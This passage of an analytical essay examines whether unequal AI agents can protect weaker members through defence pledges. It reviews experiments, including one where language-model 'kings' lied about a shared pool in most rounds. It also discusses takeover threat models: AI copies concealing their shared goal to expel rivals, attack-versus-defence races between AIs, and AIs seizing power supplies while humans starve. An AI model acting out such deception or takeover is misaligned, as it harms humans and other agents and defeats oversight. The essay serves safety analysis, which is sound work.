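D also needs to know what the others have signed. If A is bound to leave D alone, D is safe whether or not it understands the code. But if D can't read the terms, it can't tell whether they contain an exception for agents like itself, and it might give up a useful alliance with C for a promise that protects only A and B. Proof-checking would help most with this problem, if D can choose its own checker and the rule is simple enough for D to understand. A checker still wouldn't reveal forces that A had never placed under the contract. To find those, D would need its own means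 of observation, or an ally with better ones and a reason to tell D the truth.

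## What have experiments with people and AI agents found?

A general defence pledge is only one of several equilibria, and theory can't predict how often agents would reach it, but experiments give some idea. Economists have had students play small versions of the problem, with pay based on their results. The experiments with AI agents are newer and less directly related to the question.

### Paying one victim to tolerate the robbery of another

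In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012), each game has one leader and two responders. The leader can rob both responders, only one, or neither. A robbed responder loses 6, of which the leader gets 3 and the rest is destroyed. A leader who robs only one responder gives 1 of the 3 to the other, the beneficiary. Both responders then decide at the same time whether to resist. Resisting always has a cost, and the robbery fails only if both resist.

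The leader can therefore beat either responder alone but not both together. The four agents were in a similar position when A's power had grown to 65 and B and C could save D only by acting together.

When the game is played only once, a beneficiary who cares only about money never resists. The victim foresees this and gives in too. If the game continues, responders can help each other now to get help later. In Weingast's model, which this experiment tests, such help can prevent robbery altogether if players value the next period more than a quarter as much as the present one.

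Cason and Mui ran 42 sessions with 378 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia, and added data on 144 people from one of their earlier studies. The instructions used neutral words and never mentioned robbery. Some participants got new partners every period. Others kept the same partners for 50 periods, eight periods, or a random number of periods, with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each one. In some sessions, the responders could first tell each other, without the leader seeing, whether they intended to resist.

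With new partners every period and no messages, leaders robbed one of the responders 92.5 percent of the time. Keeping people together for 50 periods lowered this to 67.4 percent. In groups that lasted a random number of periods, the rate was 87.9 percent, which isn't reliably different from 92.5. These groups had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each period, far above the 1/4 that the model requires for a peaceful equilibrium, but most groups didn't reach it.

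One reason is that the leader also remembers what happened. Cason and Mui looked at eight-period games in which the leader robbed someone in at least six periods. In nine of these games, only the beneficiary resisted in the first period, and in eight of the nine the leader robbed that beneficiary next. Weingast had modeled how repetition helps responders cooperate, but not how it helps a leader punish a responder who defends the other.

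To test this explanation, Cason and Mui shuffled the responders' labels every period in some sessions, so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted. Beneficiaries then resisted 30.2 percent of the time instead of 12.8 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent. This is a problem for a defence pledge, because everyone can usually see who defends D. If C defends D and the attack succeeds anyway, C may be the next target.

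Messages reduced robbery at least as much as repetition did. When participants had new partners every period, non-binding messages lowered the robbery rate from 92.5 to 75.3 percent. When participants could send messages and stayed together for 50 periods, the rate fell below 45 percent.

Joint resistance depended most on whether the beneficiary promised to resist. If the beneficiary didn't, the two responders jointly resisted at most 4 percent of the time, whatever the victim said. If both promised, they jointly resisted 48 to 70 percent of the time, depending on how participants were matched. These rates are probably the closest we have to a measurement of how well people keep an unenforced pledge. If each person kept the promise independently and with the same probability, that probability was between 69 and 84 percent. A defence that needed three such people would succeed only 33 to 59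 percent of the time.

Those messages had only two possible values. In a later experiment, successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent when responders could communicate more freely (Cason and Mui, 2015, *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*). Cason and Mui also found the same rates of robbery and resistance whether each player was a group or a single person.

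Leaders also learned to rob one responder and bribe the other. In the first ten periods, some tried to rob both at once, and the responders defeated 69 percent of these attempts. After that, more than 95 percent of robberies had a single victim and a paid bystander. This closely fits the theory of bribed defenders and suggests that robbers would find the method without instruction.

The results carry over less easily to AI agents than to other people. Cason and Mui attribute resistance to beneficiaries who disapprove of the leader's robbery and will give up money to stop it. In their account, a beneficiary without such feelings never resists, and says so if asked. Which kind of beneficiary AI agents would resemble depends on how developers train them, so experiments with students can't settle the question.

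### Do people form groups to protect what they own?

A pledge also needs a group. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined that people without a government would form protective associations, from which a minimal state could grow. Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009) tested this idea in a laboratory experiment in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*. They gave each participant a supply of a commodity to use for producing earnings, plundering others or guarding against plunder. In only one of the experiment's two versions, participants could form groups and pool what they had.

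Smith and colleagues found that groups didn't increase cooperation and may have made conflict worse. Members who pool their strength for protection can also use it for plunder, as B, C and D can when they join forces.

Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, got a more hopeful result. Their participants could specialize in producing some goods and trade for others, but they could also steal at no cost, and no outside authority enforced anything. Property still emerged in some sessions, where people formed groups, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded one another that everyone would benefit by not stealing, and then showed by their actions that they meant it. Giving some participants private means of protection tended to make outcomes worse.

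The two experiments agree more than they first seem to. In the first, forming a group meant combining resources that members could also fight with, whereas in the second, groups helped when members used them to agree to leave each other's goods alone. Together, the experiments support the idea that property can rest on a shared expectation, as it does in Myerson's game of two claimants. They give less support to the idea that people who fear theft will protect one another simply because they are free to organize. Gains from trade also helped discourage theft in the second experiment, since an owner with nothing to trade would have had less to offer when persuading others not to steal.

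### The weakest of three players

Jandoc also ran an experiment with 132 undergraduates in 11 sessions at the University of Hawaiʻi. Three players had powers of 20, 35 and 45. No player was dominant, since the two weaker ones together had 55, more than the strongest. A randomly chosen player proposed a coalition, and its members voted on it. If a pair formed, it excluded the third player, and the stronger member could then exclude the weaker. Those who remained split $5 in proportion to their power.

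According to the theory of ruling coalitions, all three players, with $1.00, $1.75 and $2.25, should stay together, and none should agree to pair with a stronger player.

Many players did accept. Each session had 14 or 15 games with changing partners, and the first two were for practice. All three players stayed together in about 30 percent of the early paid games and 40 percent of the later ones. More than half of the first few games ended with one player taking the whole pot. The weakest player, who couldn't outweigh either of the others, never took it.

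The player with 35 usually offered to form a pair with the player with 20, who accepted 39 percent of the time. When the pair formed, the player with 35 ended up alone with the pot in 70 percent of cases. Jandoc's figures imply that a weak player who accepted got about $0.55 on average, while one who refused got about $0.77. The mistake cost only about $0.22, which may be why players were slow to learn to avoid it.

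The player with 35 did better by making the offer, which earned $2.84 on average, than by proposing that all three stay together, which earned $1.80. In the theory, foresight protects the weak. But if only the strong look ahead, foresight harms the weak, because a strong player who knows that others are short-sighted can take advantage of them.

As they gained experience, players with 20 proposed a coalition of all three more often, in 76 percent of their later proposals compared with 41 percent of their early ones. But even in the later games, the player with 35 did better by proposing a coalition of two. When Jandoc looked only at games whose players had made no short-sighted choices in the later part of the session, all three stayed together in about 47 percent of them, so short-sightedness explains only part of the gap between theory and behavior.

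Higher stakes may also help. When the last game of a session had a $50 pot, all three players stayed together in 62 percent of games, compared with 40 percent of last games with smaller pots. However, only five sessions had the $50 pot, and when Jandoc compared whole sessions, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

This is the closest test so far of the mistrust that protects D in the trio of B, C and D. Mistrust protected the weakest player in a fair number of games, and more often as players gained experience, but it was much less reliable than the theory predicts. An AI agent in D's position would have to worry about its neighbors' errors as well as its own. If B wrongly believes that A will treat it as a lasting partner, D loses its property, even though B will later regret the alliance.

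### A king among four language-model agents

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) put four AI agents in an unequal setting, where they drew on a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. The same language model ran all four, but each had its own earnings. After each round, whatever was left in the pool doubled, up to the original $120. If less than $12 was left, the pool collapsed and the game ended.

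An agent earned 1 point for every $3 it took from the pool, plus a quarter of what remained. When it took $3, it gained 1 point, but each of the four agents, including itself, lost 0.75. The taker therefore gained only 0.25 points in that round, and overuse destroyed the income of all later rounds.

There were four conditions:

- In the equal condition, all four agents chose at the same time, and none could take more than $30.
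- In the boss condition, one agent chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, but had the same limit of $30.
- In the king condition, the last agent could take everything that remained.
- In the final condition, the king also told the others how large the pool was before they chose, and could lie about it.

Borah scored how equally the four agents earned, with 1 meaning that all earned the same. Averaged over six models, the score was 4.1 percent lower with a boss than in the equal condition, about 11 percent lower with a king, and 20.5 percent lower with a king who could lie. (The text of the paper's appendix gives 10.2 percent for the king, but the figure calculated from the six models' scores is about 10.9.) Across all eleven models tested, the falls were 4.3, 14.6 and 28.6 percent.

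The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Equality, equal agents | Equality, king | Equality, lying king | Total earnings, equal agents | Total earnings, king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 1052 | 953 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.876 | 925 | 185 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.999 | 0.653 | 0.551 | 1032 | 42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.855 | 0.604 | 920 | 62 |
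| o3 | 0.995 | 0.966 | 0.953 | 929 | 551 |
| o4-mini | 0.978 | 0.930 | 0.885 | 611 | 54 |

Equality is a poor measure of the harm. With o4-mini as king, total earnings fell by 91 percent because the pool usually collapsed in the first round. The equality score fell by only 5 percent, because the four agents all had almost nothing.

Most kings also hurt themselves. The four GPT-4o-mini agents earned 1032 points when they were equal, or about 258 each. Under a king they earned 42 in total, so the king earned at least 216 fewer points than the average equal agent. If a full pool remains before the king moves, the king can take $120 for 40 points once, or leave it and earn 30 points in that round and in every later round that goes the same way. A patient king would wait until the last round to take the money. In the runs where the pool survived, the GPT-4o and o3 kings did roughly that, taking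 little until the end and then a large share.

The argument that robbers will hold back because of what they would lose later assumes that agents act on their long-term interest. Most of these kings didn't, even though the models could identify the right answer. On separate test questions, the six models chose the sustainable strategy over immediate gain at least 92 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini also picked a sustainable amount on all 50 questions of another test, yet its kings emptied the pool in the first round of every run. Another agent that questioned such a king in advance would have wrongly expected it to show restraint.

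Across all six models, kings lied about the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, usually understating it so that the others would take less. A weak agent that has to rely on a strong one to report its own actions should therefore expect to be misled.

Two of Borah's checks make the results more convincing. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two of the models, their behavior barely changed, so these models probably weren't acting out a familiar story. Borah also compared the models with people in the experiment the study copies, by Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in which 19 human kings took $18.16 on average. In their first rounds, GPT-4o kings took $17.40 and GPT-4o-mini kings took $72.60. The people played only once, so they had less reason to hold back than a model king with 11 rounds ahead of it.

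But the king is a dominant agent in this game, because the other three can't stop it, punish it, talk to each other or form a coalition. The results therefore support the view that weaker agents under a dominant one depend on its goals and judgment, but they don't show whether B, C and D could restrain A.

Several of the models are also old: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, and o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 in 2025. Newer models did not all do better. Among the five additional ones, the pool survived every run with a Gemini-3.1-Flash king, while equality fell by 75 percent with a Grok-4.1 king that could lie. Because the models differ this much, an average over them does not show how any particular AI agent would use such power.

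### Factions, votes and punishment among AI agents

Other experiments have studied groups of AI agents without a ruler. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven very small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that can serve between one and six of them at a time. If too many try, the system overloads, and the agents that held back win the round. Each model predicts demand from recent numbers, and a separate program turns the prediction into a decision.

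In the most complex version, the program also let each agent join others with a similar disposition. The agents typically settled into two opposing factions of three, with one agent left over. When the resource could serve only two agents, overload was about 12 percentage points less frequent than without factions. Factions of three kept any larger group from acting in the same way at the same time. When the resource was more plentiful, the factions made overload slightly worse.

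This is a reminder that factions don't always harm the whole group, but it's weak evidence about coalitions of robbers because the agents had no property and no way to attack. Johnson also programmed the rules for joining and leaving a faction, and leaves open whether agents would form such groups by themselves.

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) gave language models a legal problem about AI, of the kind a regulator might face. In each of five rounds, every model proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one of the proposals. A winning proposal earned its author 10 points. When ten different models played together, 30 of 120 rounds produced no winning rule, even though the models had nothing to lose. Models moved in or out of the winning bloc about 39 percent of the time.

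Models also returned favors. In groups of five copies of the same model, agents voted for someone who had just voted for them 45 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent in groups of ten different models. Part of the gap comes from group size, since random voting would produce 20 percent in groups of five and 10 percent in groups of ten. The rest may be because copies of one model find it easier to support each other. If so, a group with several copies of A's model might split between those copies and the other agents, but Hota and Jokinen didn't mix copies with outsiders, so they didn't test this. Agents also didn't have to follow the winning rules, and each had one vote, so strength played no part.

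For a pledge, it matters more whether agents will accept a loss to punish someone who has wronged another. Borah describes a 2025 experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, in which language models could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish those who didn't. Models trained to reason at length more often opted out of punishing and relied on others' contributions, and the groups earned less as a result. This looks like the volunteer's dilemma that B and C face when either could save D. The result is discouraging, though it concerns free riders in a group of equals rather than robbers.

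### An experiment that would test the pledge

Each of these experiments includes some features of a defence pledge among unequal AI agents with no dominant member, but none tests such a pledge. Jandoc's players differ in strength and none dominates, but they are people and can't make promises. Cason and Mui's responders make promises, but only to each other, and they face a leader whose role never changes. Borah's agents are language models, but none of them can resist the king.

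A direct test could use the four agents with powers of 50, 40, 30 and 21. Each owns property that earns 2 points per period, and the game has a 0.9 probability of continuing after each period, so each agent's property is worth 20 points in expected income. In each period, any agent can call for an attack on another. The rest decide at the same time whether to join the attack, join the defence or stay out. The side with more power wins, every agent that fights loses 2 points, and successful attackers divide the victim's property. If A and B robbed D and divided its property equally, each would gain 8 points.

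Researchers could then compare six conditions:

| Condition | What changes | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Agents can't communicate | How often the weak lose property without any help |
| Talk | Agents can send each other messages | The effect of communication alone |
| General pledge | Each agent can also promise publicly to defend any victim | The effect of the promise |
| Narrow pledge | The text of the promise leaves out D | Whether a membership line exposes those outside it |
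| Deposit | Agents that break the general pledge lose 10 | The effect of a penalty |
| Dominant agent | The general pledge applies, but A's power is 92 | Whether the pledge needs a balance of power |

The most informative comparison is between the general pledge and talk. Comparing the pledge with silence would exaggerate its effect, because Cason and Mui's participants resisted more once they could communicate. The deposit of 10 each is large enough to matter, since A and B would together gain 16 from robbing D but forfeit 20.

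Researchers should also vary D's power. With a power of 21, D can decide a fight between A on one side and B and C on the other, but with 19 it can't. If A protects D only because it may need D's help in such a fight, D should be noticeably safer at 21 than at 19. If A protects D because of the pledge itself, the difference should be small, and D should keep its property even with a power of 1. Researchers could describe D as a human in half of the games to see whether AI agents defend a human owner as often as they defend an AI owner.

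It is harder to find out why agents keep a pledge. A language model's only reason to earn points in an experiment is that its instructions tell it to, and developers train many models to be honest, so a model might defend D simply because it said it would. Experimenters can test this by running some games for a single period, so that breaking the pledge has no later consequences. If agents keep the pledge just as often in these games, they are probably not acting from fear of what the others will do next. D would be safe with such agents, but its safety would depend on their training, so the arrangement wouldn't be self-enforcing.

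Researchers should also record whom A attacks after a failed robbery. If A turns on whichever agent defended D, as the leaders did with disloyal beneficiaries, a pledge that works in the first few periods may fail later. Games that last only one or two periods would be too short to show this.

The test would need many more games than Borah ran. Suppose D lost its property in four of five runs under one condition and in one of five under the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about a fifth of the time. If a pledge lowered the share of games in which D is robbed from 60 to 40 percent, researchers would need about 97 independent groups in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would also have to vary the models, their positions and the wording of the instructions between groups, because repeated runs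 of one model with the same instructions may produce nearly the same game each time.

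## What does this imply where AI systems hold resources?

AI agents already handle money and computers, but these belong to somebody else, whereas researchers running an experiment can declare that four language models own property. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes agents that buy household goods, arrange travel and write software. In an example Kolt says is not hypothetical, a company founder has one agent do market research, a second design a product and a third prepare forecasts for investors, with no human oversight after the first instructions. Agents like these might also need to buy data or negotiate a license.

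The agents own nothing, however. According to *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), an AI system is the property of whoever created it, like other software. The owner may copy, change or delete it, and may take whatever it earns. An AI can't make an enforceable contract of its own. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying AI legal personhood. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about a discount, the airline suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay.

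An AI might get closer to ownership through a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that software could make all the decisions for an American limited liability company, even after its last human member had left. It isn't clear that courts would accept this.

If one firm's agents stole from another firm today, a court would treat the case as a dispute between the firms, and a government much stronger than either would enforce the ruling. The problem of the four agents arises only if AI agents pursue goals of their own and no government can overpower them.

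### Copies that act as one agent

Copies of an AI system count as one agent if they share a goal, but they may be separate agents if they work for rival owners. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the first human-level AI might crowd out investment in any others, so there might be only one such agent even if it runs as millions of copies.

Suppose C and D turn out to be copies with the same goal. They then count as one agent with power 51, against 50 for A and 40 for B. None of the three dominates, and any two can beat the third. In the expulsion game this trio is stable, so all three keep their property, including A, which would have lost everything if C and D had been separate agents.

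But this assumes that A and B know about the copies. If they don't, B will join C and D in expelling A, 91 to 50. B expects to be safe afterward because it assumes C and D don't trust each other. But they trust each other completely, so they expel B, 51 to 40, and own everything. If the others had known, C and D would have had only 36 percent, so they have a strong reason to hide that they are copies. And if A were secretly a copy of any one of the others, that pair would already be dominant.

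Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a general right to privacy because secrecy makes it harder to judge how strong an AI is, which makes war more likely. In the example, B also needs to know which of its neighbors share a goal, which is another reason to deny that right.

Systems with different goals may still behave alike if developers trained them in the same way. If a hundred agents decide independently and each is 60 percent likely to keep a defence pledge, a majority defends 97 percent of the time. But if the hundred run on three models, each with a third of the power, and all copies of a model make the same choice, a majority defends only when at least two models keep the pledge. That happens 65 percent of the time, and adding more copies wouldn't help.

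### Capturing or destroying hardware

Suppose a thousand equally powerful systems run on three models, with 400, 350 and 250 copies, and the copies of each model share a goal. To become dominant, the largest group would have to add 201 copies on new machines, giving it 601 against 600. If it captured machines from the other two groups instead, it would need only 101, because each capture would add a copy to its side and remove one from theirs, leaving 501 against 499.

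This makes robbery more tempting, but it also gives bystanders more reason to resist. If all of D's power comes from its hardware, A becomes dominant by capturing all of it. B and C could then lose everything they own, not just the 5 each they would lose to ordinary insecurity. They should therefore be much more willing to defend D, provided they notice the attack in time.

D can also make itself less worth robbing by destroying its own hardware. Destroying one unit is enough to keep A from becoming dominant, because A would then have 70, the same as B and C together. To make the robbery unprofitable, D has to be able to destroy more. If D's hardware is worth 20 to A, and A would lose 2 by fighting and 5 to later insecurity, D has to be able to destroy at least 65 percent of it. If A could earn so much by running extra copies that the hardware was worth 40, D would have to be able to destroy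 about 83 percent.

Once D has been defeated, it loses nothing by wrecking what is left, so the threat is fairly believable. But A could offer to let D keep a quarter of the hardware if it hands over the rest intact, and D would do better to accept.

Salib and Goldstein suggest a system for humans that might avoid this temptation, a "dead hand" like the one the Soviet Union built for its nuclear weapons. It would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs took over. They think this might hurt AIs a great deal and humans only modestly, because most ordinary computing doesn't use such chips. But it could go off by mistake, or an agent could gain control of it and threaten everybody else.

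### Growing faster than a pledge can form

If A's power doubles every six months while the others' stays the same, A passes 91 and becomes dominant in a little over five months. If the others' power instead doubles every year, A takes a little over ten months. If all four grow at the same rate, A never becomes dominant, however fast that rate is. A pledge that takes a year to negotiate and verify would come too late in the first two cases.

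In *The Polarity Problem* (2023), the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race of this kind. The first advanced AI prepares an attack that would permanently disable a second one, which started later and is preparing a defence. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag time + defence time

where the lag is how much later the second AI started. If an attack takes 10 days to prepare, the lag is 6 days and a defence takes 5, the attack comes on day 10 and the defence would have been ready on day 11. With a lag of 4 days, the defence is ready on day 9 and both AIs survive. The time an AI needs to become capable of attack or defence drops out of the comparison, because it delays both of them equally.

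Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months but thinks attacks and defences will take only days. Their illustrative probabilities then give at least a 92 percent chance that only one AI survives. A pledge is a kind of defence, so defence time would include the time its members need to inspect one another and agree on terms.

Their basic model has only two AIs. With more, it is harder for the leader to become dominant. In the four-agent example, A can't do so by disabling just one of the others, since even without B, the remaining two have 51 against A's 50. A would have to disable at least two of them before they were ready. That protects the group, but A could still disable just D if nobody came to D's defence.

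### Is one superintelligence safer than many?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humans would be safer with many superintelligent AIs than with one. Suppose each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI comes to dominate, humans have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If there are many AIs, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Humans might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states often do.

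If each of ten AIs independently has a one in ten chance of sharing humanity's values, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one does, but only about one chance in 7,000 that most do. The case for many AIs therefore depends almost entirely on what a friendly minority could achieve. In the expulsion game, only the seven weakest of ten nearly equal agents remain, so a single friendly AI would lose everything if it were among the three strongest.

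The AIs' values may not be independent either. If every developer used the same flawed training method, ten AIs might all turn out friendly or all unfriendly. Humans would then have about the same 10 percent chance as with one AI, but would also face the risk of wars between AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognize that humans could die as bystanders in such wars, and that frequent conflict could make a single AI the safer option.

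The best reply is that a minority can matter a great deal when the others are divided, as D does when A faces B and C. If D were the friendly AI, A would have a reason to respect what D cared about, including humans. But this depends on exactly how power is divided among the unfriendly AIs, which humans may have little control over.

### What would rights to contract, own and sue change?

Salib and Goldstein start by modeling humans and AIs as two players in a game, each able to attack the other. Attacks by humans include shutting down or retraining the AIs, while an attack by AIs aims to disempower humans permanently.

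| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is the prisoner's dilemma they expect under present law. Both sides attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000.

In one version of the game, a right not to be deleted makes AIs just well enough off that they obey humans instead of attacking. But it works only by transferring value from humans to the AIs, and small changes in the payoffs can make it fail. If a lone attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AIs at least 1,000 to prevent an attack, which would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone.

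Trade, by contrast, can make both sides better off. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own what they earn and sue those who harm them. In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the two can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

This calculation does not account for impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but sometimes no number is enough. If d is the discount factor from one exchange to the next, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Frequent trade is therefore much better at keeping the peace. With one exchange a day, the threshold means valuing next year at least 80 percent as much as this year, and with one a month, more than 99 percent as much.

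Even then, each side should attack if it is sure the other will. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17 percent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs rights before they become dangerous, partly to show them that humans intend to trade.

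Trade protects the weak less when there are many players. In the two-player game, an AI that attacks humans loses its only trading partner. But suppose D is humanity, and A gains 3 per period from trade with each of the other three. If A robs D while B and C keep trading with it, A loses 3 per period, or 27 in total when d is 0.9 per period. If B and C stop trading too, A loses 81. A prize of 50 would therefore tempt A only if B and C kept trading. But B and C would each give up 27 by boycotting A for good, so each would rather leave the boycott to the other.

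In another respect, having many players helps. Salib and Goldstein explain that humans and AIs can't simply sign a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left, or nobody left to sue. But if A destroys D, B and C are still there and could enforce such a contract, as long as those who broke it had less than half of the total power.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could let an AI of moderate power, one that is dangerous but still has something to lose from war, grow rich until it was strong enough to take everything. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs might have to report how they used their computing power, and might not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped an AI to escape control, even if it had harmed nobody yet. An AI with savings has reason to fear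 a fine, unless it expects to be deleted anyway.

Someone must still be able to collect the fine. B and C could help, since A's dominance would threaten them as much as it would threaten humans. This makes the proposal more plausible than it looks in a two-player game. But B and C would have no similar reason to stop all AIs from growing relative to humans, and they might prefer a rule that held back only their rivals.

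### Agents that refuse to rob

Another approach is to build AI agents that won't take part in a seizure even when doing so would be advantageous. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose agents that are loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break important laws for them. The law would impose duties on these agents without giving them rights.

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for their employer, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid getting caught with drugs. O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments, where a staff of AI henchmen would carry out unlawful orders more readily than human officials do.

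In effect, the proposal brings in agents who will keep at least part of a defence pledge. If B won't steal regardless of the profit, A can't recruit it to attack C and D by offering it a larger share of the spoils.

But even if B and C refuse to help rob D, A can still rob D alone if they don't defend it. Criminal law mostly forbids harmful acts, and American law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers. Designers would have to give agents a further duty to help victims, which is riskier because an agent that mistook the victim for the attacker would join the wrong side.

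There may also be a market for henchmen, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, since criminals want capable and loyal workers too. They suggest penalizing people who develop or use such agents, and requiring proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it in a sensitive setting. Another option, keeping henchmen from using large computing facilities, would reduce their power directly, but only if others control the facilities. If A owns its data centers, somebody has to be strong enough to shut them down.

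Law-following agents also wouldn't protect D from a bad law. If a legislature took away humans' property rights, these agents might help enforce that law. Kolt expects AI agents to take part in writing, interpreting and enforcing law, including the rules that govern AIs themselves, and an agent that could change the law wouldn't need to break it. O'Keefe and colleagues find law-following agents especially attractive in a democracy because elected legislatures have a legitimate claim to make the rules. This is a good reason to prefer such agents while people control the legislature, but the agents wouldn't protect people if they lost that control.

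### Humans as the weak member

If humans became the weakest agents, AI agents might still want their work. Salib and Goldstein imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is still better off hiring the accountant, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might still hire them to look after its servers if its own computing time was valuable enough.

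Whether an AI has reason to support people depends on which resource it is short of. An AI short of chips but with plenty of energy could compensate people with energy. An AI short of energy would have little reason to support people, since they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein think its best option would then be to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Useful work doesn't guarantee a living either. Alice will pay Betty at most $500 an hour, so if Betty needed $600 an hour to survive, she couldn't live on the job. And if Betty owned a house worth more to Alice than many years of tax returns, the value of Betty's work might not stop Alice from taking the house.

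Humans' wealth alone gives stronger agents a reason to trade with them, but Salib and Goldstein point out that this reason disappears once the AIs have bought what they want. Until then, that wealth also makes humans a more valuable target. Humans with no work to offer would depend more on other owners' fear of being the next target, a fear Assadi described to Filan.

Humans might also count as allies if they had D's power of 21, since A would need them against B and C. But they would have to act together. If people with just 1 of the 21 units sided with B and C, A would lose by 70 to 71. Treating humanity as one player hides this problem, since governments and companies might each make their own deal with a different AI.

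An AI that cares about humans would protect them even if they had nothing to offer. Suppose B is such an AI. It can protect D from A acting alone but not from A and C acting together, so either A or C would still need its own reason to refuse to join the other.

Humans have the most to offer while they own the chip factories and power stations that AIs depend on. They could use that time to get their property covered by any agreement among the AIs. But if A accepts the terms only because it needs a human power station, it can ignore them once it has built its own, unless B and C would still come to D's defence.
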